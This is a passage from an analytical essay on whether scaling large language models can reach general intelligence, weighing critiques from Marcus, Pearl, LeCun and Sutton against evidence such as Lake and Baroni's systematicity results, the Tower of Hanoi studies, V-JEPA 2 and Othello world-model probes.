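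The mathematics supports a version of this. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, the average loss is

L = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the unpredictability of the text, which corresponds to E in the scaling law. KL(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they are the same. A model whose loss fell to E would therefore give the murderer's name its true probability given everything earlier in the book.

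Real models have not reached the lowest possible loss, and training them to reduce average loss gives them very little incentive to learn to solve the murders in detective novels. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model raises the probability it gives the murderer's name from 10% to 90%, its average loss on the book falls by ln(9)/100,000, or about 0.00002. Predicting punctuation slightly better could reduce the loss far more. The model could also guess the murderer without following the clues, from the conventions of the genre or from a review it saw in training.

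A sceptic can use this calculation to argue that loss may fall a long way without much understanding. A supporter can reply that models learn the easy patterns first, so the remaining improvements are increasingly in passages like the last page of the novel, and a tiny drop in loss may reflect a big gain in reasoning. OpenAI makes nearly the same claim when it predicts that smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. I think it could be true, but some of what is left to predict must be details that better reasoning wouldn't help with, such as telephone numbers and people's middle names, and nobody knows how much.

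Another worry is that a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce the false things people write. Google DeepMind researchers have similarly objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. However, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% without examples, against 29.5% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that better modelling of the data can by itself make a model more truthful, though Chinchilla still got more than half of the questions wrong.

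### Learning from examples in the prompt

The best early evidence of generality was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words followed by their French translations, and the model would translate the next word without any change to its weights. It was trained only to predict text, but it could perform a new task from a few examples, unlike a kernel method for pricing flats.

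It is less clear how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt. Chinchilla answered 16.6% of one set of factual questions correctly without examples, 31.5% with five examples and 35.5% with 64. Five questions about other subjects can hardly have taught it the facts it needed, and more likely showed it what kind of answer was wanted, so that it could use knowledge it already had. On another set of questions, its score was slightly lower with 64 examples than with five. Success with prompt examples is therefore good evidence that one network has many abilities, but weaker evidence that it can acquire new ones.

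Other evidence of transfer has the same problem. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 58 of 62 varied tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, without being trained separately for each. Practice at some kinds of text may have made it better at others, or its training text, which was more than four times as long as Gopher's, may have contained more of every kind of text.

### What "scaling" means in 2026

Scaling mostly meant larger pretraining runs until late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Developers had found two other ways to use computation to make models more capable.

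Reinforcement learning can train a model on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in 10 out of 100 attempts. A program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the 10 successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can find methods that were not in its training text. The same procedure works for actions, such as editing a program, where automatic tests check whether the program runs correctly.

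The other was to let the model compute for longer before answering. An LLM does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and store partial results. According to OpenAI, this drastically increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. The scaling law for pretraining therefore can't predict these gains.

For a while, the new methods were a better use of computation than larger pretraining runs. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the research group Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. OpenAI's chart fits that view, because its pretraining scores improved again in 2026. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI systems helping with the work. It doesn't give separate figures, so the chart doesn't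 show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better methods.

This makes the sufficiency view more plausible but also harder to test, and even harder to tell apart from the component view. In 2022 its supporters had to claim that a much larger GPT-3 would be enough, but now they can also count reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and improved training methods as scaling. They need to say in advance which changes would count as new components, or the view will be true of almost any future deep network.

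### Data, cost and diminishing returns

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. Hoffmann's estimates imply that a model with 1 trillion parameters makes the best use of computation when trained on 21.2 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 trillion parameters when trained on 216.2 trillion. Developers often want even more text, because although these ratios give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, a smaller model trained on extra text is cheaper to run afterwards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The internet has a limited supply of text. Sutskever said in late 2024 that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end" (reported in the newsletter Understanding AI).

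Developers who run short of new text can reuse what they have. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating the data up to four times was almost as good as having new data, with diminishing returns after that. A developer with 50 trillion usable tokens could then get the value of nearly 200 trillion. Models can also generate training text for other models, and reinforcement learning creates its own data as long as there are problems to attempt and a way to check the answers. These methods seem good enough to prevent a lack of data from suddenly halting progress. They help least in subjects with little text and no reliable way to check answers.

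The computation required may be a harder limit. Hoffmann's estimate for the 10-trillion-parameter model is 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, about 30 times the 4 × 10²⁶ that *AI in 2025* estimates for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size, and OpenAI soon withdrew it from its service for developers. *AI in 2025* attributes this to the expense of running very large models and a shortage of suitable hardware, and finds no breakdown in the scaling laws. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a similar argument that the slowdown is temporary, partly because even rich companies need time to build data centres. The improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 supports these explanations.

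Supporters also point to falling prices. OpenAI has claimed that the price of a unit of intelligence drops 40-fold each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. Even if that figure is right, it covers only abilities that models already have, so new abilities may not be affordable.

Under the scaling law, each halving of the avoidable loss takes about 100 times the computation, so returns diminish. Reinforcement learning has followed a similar pattern. In OpenAI's charts for o1 and its successor o3, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88% while the computation for this training grew roughly 10,000-fold, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in spending would still be well worth it if it produced a machine that can do original science, but not if it only made autocomplete slightly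 better.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that abilities transfer between tasks. Nobody can train a model separately on everything people do, and much of what people do has no set of correct answers to train on. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but it can't check whether a research question was worth asking or whether a manager handled a dispute well until long afterwards, if ever. A model has to transfer what it learns from checkable tasks to tasks that can't be checked this way if it is to reach general intelligence.

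This claim also has the least direct support. The fall in error is measurable, and the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that further training can extend reasoning where answers can be checked. The evidence on other tasks is more anecdotal. In a newsletter from late November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AIs were still "remarkably bad" at writing, although he also quoted Dan Hendrycks's praise for the writing of Google's new Gemini Neon. If skill at proofs carried over easily to everything else, one would expect less disagreement about how well AIs write. Good results on ordinary tests aren't conclusive, because the more text developers train on, the harder it is to find a task that the text didn't already cover.

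## Can a network trained to predict data reason about what it has not seen?

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks have trouble with anything too unlike their training examples. He told Leah Hoffmann that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators, meaning they fit a curve to data. The sufficiency view is right only if the curve also works far from the data, because a general intelligence would face tasks outside its training.

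Critics who say that deep learning only fits curves may mean that a network can't combine familiar parts in new ways, that it can't tell causes from correlations, or that it can't carry out a long chain of reasoning. A reply to one of these charges may not answer the others.

### Combining familiar parts

A child who learns what "skip" means can also understand "skip backwards" and "skip around a cone twice". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability, called systematicity, and therefore can't be good models of the mind. A symbolic program can contain the rule "to do X twice, do X and then do X again". X is a variable, so the rule works for any action, including one the program has just learned. A network has no obvious counterpart to X. It might learn "jump twice" and "run twice" as separate patterns and be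 unable to interpret "skip twice".

Marcus has used a simple example of the problem since the 1990s. Suppose a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. Most people asked to copy 1111 would answer 1111, but a simple network will typically output 1110. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input digit is always 0 during training, so the weights attached to it never change. The output unit for the last digit learns to produce 0 every time.

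If every number in the training examples ends in 0, "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the examples equally well, so any learner needs some other reason to prefer one rule. In his 2018 essay "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", Marcus argued that deep learning was good at interpolating between known examples and much worse at going beyond them. He proposed keeping it as "one tool among many".

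Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether a network could learn to prefer systematic rules from training alone. They invented a small language in which words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them:

| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
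| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |

"Fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on either side of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The right output for "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. The researchers showed 25 people 14 examples and asked them to carry out 10 new instructions. People got the output exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the output was longer than any in the examples.

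The network was a tiny transformer, the design behind LLMs, with about 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. In every task it received some examples and had to answer new instructions, so it could do well only by learning how to work out a new language from examples. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on the language they had given to people. The training tasks had not included that language's rules. The network answered correctly 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% for longer outputs.

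The network matched people closely partly because the researchers had put human-like mistakes into its training answers, about as often as people made them. More impressively, the best of ten training runs got every instruction right when the researchers always took the network's most probable answer. The network had no symbolic parts, so this result is strong evidence against the claim that an ordinary neural network can't be systematic.

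In one standard test, the training data include the command "jump" only by itself, and the network then has to carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". Ordinary training gave an error rate of 99.27%, and Lake and Baroni's method cut it to 0.22%. But the method's error rate was 100% on tests with longer outputs than those in training, or with sentences that had new and more complex structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the particular instructions are new.

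Marcus could fairly reply that the network was still interpolating, but between tasks instead of sentences. A defender of networks could answer that people also get better at this with practice. The defender could also point out that Lake and Baroni note how many years of education mathematics and programming take. The two sides would then disagree about how wide a range of tasks a model must practise on before that range includes the tasks people care about.

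LLMs have trained on a far wider range of text than Lake and Baroni's network, and their results are much better. Still, Lake and Baroni's preliminary experiments suggested that GPT-4 had problems with systematicity. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model is unlikely to have simply remembered a solution, since Knuth still thought the problem was open. It may well have combined methods it had seen elsewhere, but combining familiar parts is what Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks couldn't do systematically. Knuth's problem is less clear evidence than the invented language, though, because nobody outside Anthropic can check how closely the training text resembled it.

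### Telling causes from correlations

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities and causes, wrote in *The Book of Why* (2018) that deep learning had produced "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". He distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning. Seeing means predicting one thing from another, doing means predicting the result of an action, and imagining means working out what would have happened if something had been different. He thinks a system that learns only from observations is stuck at seeing.

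Suppose two neighbouring dogs, Rex and Bella, keep a street awake. Someone keeps a record for 100 nights:

| | Bella barks | Bella is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Rex barks | 45 | 5 |
| Rex is quiet | 5 | 45 |

Perhaps Rex barks at random on half of the nights, and Bella copies him 90% of the time. Or perhaps Bella barks at random on half of the nights, and Rex copies her 90% of the time. Both explanations produce this table. In either case, Bella barks on 10% of the nights when Rex is quiet. A network that learned to predict one dog from the other would have the same loss under both explanations, and recording another million nights would not show which one is right.

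The explanations come apart if the neighbours send Rex to a kennel. Pearl writes do(X) for an action that sets X from outside, to distinguish it from merely observing X:

If Rex sets off Bella: P(Bella barks | do(Rex quiet)) = 0.1

If Bella sets off Rex: P(Bella barks | do(Rex quiet)) = 0.5

Imagining what would have happened is harder still. Suppose the kennel experiment shows that Rex does set off Bella. The neighbours now want to know whether, on a particular night when both dogs barked, Bella would have barked without him. She might copy Rex on 90% of nights and do the opposite on the rest. In that case she must have been copying him that night, so she would have been quiet without him. Or she might copy him on 80% of nights, bark regardless on 10%, and stay quiet regardless on 10%. Then there is a one in nine chance that she would have barked anyway. The kennel experiment would give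 the same results in both cases, however often the neighbours repeated it.

This is a limit in principle, but it applies to people as well as networks. A statistician with only the table couldn't tell which dog starts the barking without also assuming something about what causes it.

LLMs learn from more than tables. Their training text includes drug trial reports, repair manuals and recipes, which all describe what people did and what happened next. It also includes sentences like "We put Rex in a kennel for a week and didn't hear a sound from Bella", and a model can predict the end of that sentence well only if it gets the result of the intervention right. A model can therefore learn about causes just by predicting text, much as a student can learn from a chemistry textbook without doing any experiments.

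Models can also act. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again has carried out an intervention, and reinforcement learning can adjust the agent's weights according to the result.

These replies answer the claim that a model trained on prediction can't learn about causes at all, but they don't resolve all of Pearl's worry. People often write that one thing causes another when they have seen only a correlation, and a text predictor learns from those sentences too. A model that can repeat the results of known experiments might still do badly where nobody has run one. Acting helps most where experiments are quick and harmless, as in software, and much less in medicine. Pearl's argument establishes what a system can't learn from observation alone. To show that LLMs can't reason about causes, he would also need to show that they can't learn it from their training text or their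 actions.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models were not good at repeating a simple procedure many times, even though these models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers gave the models four kinds of puzzle whose size could be varied, and checked every move with a simulator.

In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the player first has to move the other n − 1 discs out of the way, and afterwards has to move them back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

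M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

This gives 31 moves for 5 discs, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking version of Claude was nearly perfect with 5 discs, and models began to fail at around 8. Just before accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their length limits. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, which is probably the most damaging result, because a person given the algorithm would only have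 to follow its steps.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus read the paper as confirming older warnings about reasoning models. The best-known reply to the paper is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen says Claude Opus did most of the writing. Marcus dismisses the reply as a joke full of errors, but at least one of its objections is correct.

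That objection concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. This was a serious mistake, but it doesn't explain the whole collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

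Lawsen also objected that long solutions don't fit into a model's output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits a solution for 12 discs but not 13. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before reaching that limit, and suggested that they were cutting their answers short. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain some unfinished answers but not wrong moves, and with 10 discs Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake after about 100 moves.

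A better explanation for much of the collapse is that a small chance of error on each move adds up. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves about 0.003% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally good at every move. But this can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with 10.

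Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Many textbooks contain this program, so the models may have remembered it. Running a correct program would still produce the moves. Whether the model "solved" the puzzle depends on whether the test is of the network alone or of the network together with a computer.

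Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that Timothy Duggan and three colleagues at Tufts University later found a similar failure in models that control robots from images and instructions. The best model succeeded 34% of the time on a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, and none succeeded with four blocks. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four, and used almost a hundred times less energy. Marcus sees this as vindication for the Apple paper. The study supports the general pattern, but it is weak evidence about LLMs, because the three-block puzzle takes only seven moves and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already manage 31.

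### The neurosymbolic proposal

Neurosymbolic AI joins a neural network to a program that works with explicit symbols and rules. In a robot that moves blocks, for example, the network can recognise the blocks in a camera image, and a symbolic planner can search for a sequence of legal moves. The planner's rules contain variables, so the same rules work for 4 blocks or 40. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that this approach is the most promising way to get both pattern recognition and robust reasoning, and they reject the idea that scaling alone is enough.

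This is a version of the component view, although Marcus is not sure that AGI should be the aim. In a talk that R&D World describes, he named the protein program AlphaFold 3 as his favourite AI system because it is so specialised, and said that "maybe we don't need AGI right now".

Two of the field's best-known critics of LLMs reject Marcus's solution. Sutton has praised Marcus's arguments about the limits of LLMs, but he told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One difficulty is that gradient descent relies on calculating how a small change in a weight would affect the error, which is hard to do through a rule that either applies or doesn't. Engineers can avoid this by training the network separately, but then somebody has to write the symbolic part. Marcus concedes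 that the Tufts hybrid was built for one purpose, and says he would prefer a general system that could work out which rules it needs.

In November 2026 Marcus said that AI companies had already adopted his idea. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with ordinary programming while letting the public believe they are just making the models bigger. He thinks these additions are "patches" and that the field has to start from scratch.

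The companies do use a lot of ordinary code. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code for its programming assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines, not counting the model. Such code can enforce a rule that a model might break. If a shop instructs its refund assistant never to refund more than $500, the assistant may sometimes approve a larger refund anyway, but the program that makes the payment can block it. In 2024 OpenAI got a model to follow a required format 93% of the time by training alone, and 100% of the time by adding a rule that blocked every other output.

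It is less clear that this code does the reasoning. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with every new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks. Infobae reports that better software around the model raised one ARC-AGI-3 score from 63.9% to 99.1%, but that the best score with the same minimal software also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and November. The accusation of secrecy is weak too, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about this kind of software.

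Marcus has also cited GPT-6 Astra as evidence for his view. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the Physics Forums user gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction, that the model looked like a genuine advance and that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate symbolic models of the world. If Astra does this, it supports Marcus's case that symbols are useful. But a supporter of the sufficiency view could also claim the result, because a network trained by the usual methods would be producing the symbols. Lawsen's test is ambiguous in the same way, since a network wrote the program and ordinary software would run it.

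Some critics say Marcus used to claim that LLMs are the wrong approach and has retreated to the weaker claim that they need help from other software. This is a bit unfair, because he already described deep learning as one tool among many in 2018 and called for hybrids of deep learning and symbols in 2022. His central claim has hardly changed, but the evidence he uses for it has. In August 2025 he pointed out that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess, and now he also cites successes. If he treats a model's failures as evidence that it needs symbols and its successes as evidence that it must be using them, it is hard to see what result would count against him. He could fix this by naming a task that no network will manage unless people design the symbolic part for it.

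### Which limits are permanent?

Pearl's limit is permanent because no learner can find out from the table alone which dog starts the barking. Marcus's binary example shows another permanent limit, since examples that fit two rules can't by themselves determine which rule is right. Both limits also apply to the human brain, which presumably gets its preference for some rules over others from evolution and experience, so neither limit keeps networks below human intelligence. They are reasons to care about what a network learns from and which assumptions its design favours.

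Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed a limit in principle, and Lake and Baroni's network is a counterexample to the strongest form of that claim. The network failed on longer and more complex sentences, but it was a very small model trained in a particular way. Larger networks may also fail on tasks different enough from their training, though nobody has proved how different the tasks would have to be.

Apple tested models from early 2025 on its puzzles, and their collapse at 8 discs may be weak evidence about models from late 2026. Even so, a model that writes out every move will always fail on long enough puzzles, because its output has a limit and any chance of error at each step adds up. People working by hand have the same problem. They deal with it by checking their work, writing things down and using computers, and LLMs can do the same when the software around them allows it.

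## Do current systems lack a model of the world or the ability to keep learning?

Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Rich Sutton all helped to create the methods behind today's LLMs, and all three think that LLMs lack something a generally intelligent machine would need. LeCun wants a machine that can predict the results of its actions in the physical world and use those predictions to plan. Sutton wants it to learn from the results of its actions, and Sutskever wants it to pick up new skills as readily as people do, including on the job. All three would build the missing parts out of neural networks and train them differently from today's LLMs, whereas Marcus would add symbols to the networks.

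### A machine that plans by predicting

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do, largely by watching. He proposed a design with six modules. In a robot fetching a cup, a perception module would turn camera images into an estimate of where things are. An actor would propose a series of movements, and a world model would predict where they lead. A cost module would score the predicted outcome, using built-in drives and a learned estimate of future costs. A short-term memory would store the estimates, predictions and scores, and a configurator would adjust the other modules to the task.

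The actor can then change the movements to lower the predicted cost before the robot moves. It can do this by gradient descent because every module is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in its input would affect its output. In familiar situations, the robot could skip the planning and react directly.

The world model is the hardest part to build. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token, but there are too many possible next video frames to list. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that must output a single frame and is scored on its pixels does best by averaging the two futures, which produces a faint ball on each side. Modern video generators avoid this by picking one future at random, but they still have to generate every visible detail, including each blade of grass.

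LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each of two related inputs, such as the start and end of a clip, into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor then tries to predict the second representation from the first. Since the error depends only on the representations, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. But the encoder could also produce the same representation for every input, which would be useless even though the predictor would always be right, so training needs some way to prevent this collapse.

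### What V-JEPA 2 did with a robot

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the idea at Meta with LeCun on the team. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and minimising

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, and P is the predictor. Δ marks where the missing patches are, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a slowly moving average of earlier versions of E. Gradient descent doesn't adjust Ē directly, which helps prevent collapse.

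The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. It predicts the representation of the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement. To give the robot a task, they show it a photograph of the result they want. A planner tries many movements in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the photograph's representation. The arm makes the first movement, and the planner starts again from the new camera image.

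The researchers tested the system in two labs that were not in its training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations.

| Success rate | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
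| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

A comparison with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, bears more directly on LeCun's case against generating video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many options, so it simulated each option about 150 times faster. But Cosmos is a much larger model and considered fewer options, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting representations.

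These are good results for so little robot data, and they support LeCun's claim that a machine can learn a lot about the physical world by watching. But the researchers gave the robot considerable help. They tried camera positions by hand until one worked, and for pick-and-place they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, which left the robot less to plan. Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to an LLM, and the combined system got the best scores for its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. LLMs and world models may therefore end up as parts of the same system.

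### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop such models. It raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported that LeCun gave no definite date for a first model. The company has also been secretive about its progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Outsiders therefore have to judge the approach mainly by its research papers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle as supporting JEPA's aim but showing that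 current models are still brittle.

The most ambitious claim came in October from Balestriero and LeCun (2026). Their paper, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, examines when image models and text models organise the world in the same way. They took 1,024 captioned pictures, found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a text model, and measured the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, or about 1.8 shared neighbours out of ten, and the best LLM they tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154, or about 1.5.

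A paper by Balestriero and LeCun suggests that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn how scenes resemble each other. On the same collection of texts, the JEPA needed 42 times fewer training samples to match a next-word predictor. But it learned from pairs of texts that describe the same scene, and most text doesn't come in such pairs. An AI influencer quoted by Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, greeted the paper with "Yann LeCun was right", but the test doesn't measure reasoning or planning, and Balestriero and LeCun say their theory doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions.

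### Errors that add up

LeCun has also argued in talks since 2023 that LLMs have a flaw that more training can't remove. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. If each step has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, then an answer of n steps stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. The same arithmetic explains part of the collapse in models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

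The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose the model corrects 90% of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and 100 steps succeed 90% of the time. For 1,000 steps the figure is back to 37%, so correction makes much longer tasks possible without removing the limit. How well correction works depends on the task. A programmer's tests will catch many errors, but a false assumption at the start of a legal argument may go unnoticed and make everything after it wrong, which also violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

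V-JEPA 2 has the same problem. Assran and colleagues report that its predictions get less accurate further into the future, which makes long plans unreliable. They therefore have the system make one movement, check the result and plan again. An LLM agent does the same when it runs a program, reads the error message and edits the code. LeCun's argument therefore counts against any system that works for a long time without checking its results, and gives little reason to single out LLMs.

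### World models that nobody designed

If LLMs already contain world models, LeCun's main complaint about them is much weaker. The best-known evidence that they do is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on millions of randomly generated games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves. The network had no access to the board or the rules, yet only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal.

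The researchers then trained a probe, a small second network that identifies what is on each square from the activity inside the first. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The probe could have computed the board itself, so the researchers also altered the first network's activity to represent one disc as the other colour. That network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to represent the board, and used that representation, simply because it helped to predict moves.

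Othello is a small, simple world, and networks don't always learn such accurate models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. LeCun would expect a network to predict familiar routes well without having learned an accurate map.

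In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can pursue many goals, including goals with several steps, anyone who can observe its choices could extract a model of its environment from them. Suppose a lever opens a door on 70% of pulls. One could let the agent choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times in 100 pulls or having it open more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it. The value of k at which it switches reveals the probability that a pull opens the door.

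If P is the true probability that an action has a given result, and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. For the lever, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 must have information that puts the probability within 7 percentage points. With n = 10,001, the margin is 0.7 points.

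The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which has finitely many states, fixed probabilities, and no dead ends. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they extracted a fairly accurate model even though their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

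The theorem shows that an agent must have a good world model if it succeeds at enough long tasks. It doesn't show that LLMs are such agents, so someone can accept it and still doubt that LLMs have good world models. It also doesn't require the agent to use its model to plan. On this evidence, LeCun is right that a general agent needs a world model, and Richens and colleagues suggest that building one in deliberately could have advantages. But a network could also acquire one through training, as the sufficiency view expects.

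### Learning from experience

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton criticized LLMs for learning to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said predicting the next word isn't a goal, because it doesn't involve trying to change anything in the world. A reinforcement learning agent acts, sees what follows and receives a reward, so it has some basis for finding out that it was wrong. An LLM's weights don't change when something unexpected happens in a conversation.

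Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had proposed an alternative that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They wanted agents that learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations, and that act on the world through more than text. Rewards should come from results, such as whether a user slept better, and not from an expert's opinion of the advice. They also thought agents should be free to develop non-human ways of reasoning, because a machine that had copied human thought a few centuries ago would have reasoned about physics like Newton and never reached quantum mechanics.

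Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using a program to check them. Companies now train LLMs in much the same way on tasks with checkable answers. A model rewarded when its code passes the tests has something that looks very much like a goal, and it learns from what happens when the code runs, even if that contradicts what people have written. Sutton's description is much more accurate for models that have had only pretraining than for the models of 2026.

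Part of Sutton's complaint still stands. When Patel raised the models' success at mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. Training by trial and error also usually consists of separate exercises, and it ends before customers get the model. When answers can't be checked, the reward still depends on human or AI opinion. Developers have therefore made a lot of progress on getting models to learn from results, but not on building a single agent that keeps learning over a long life.

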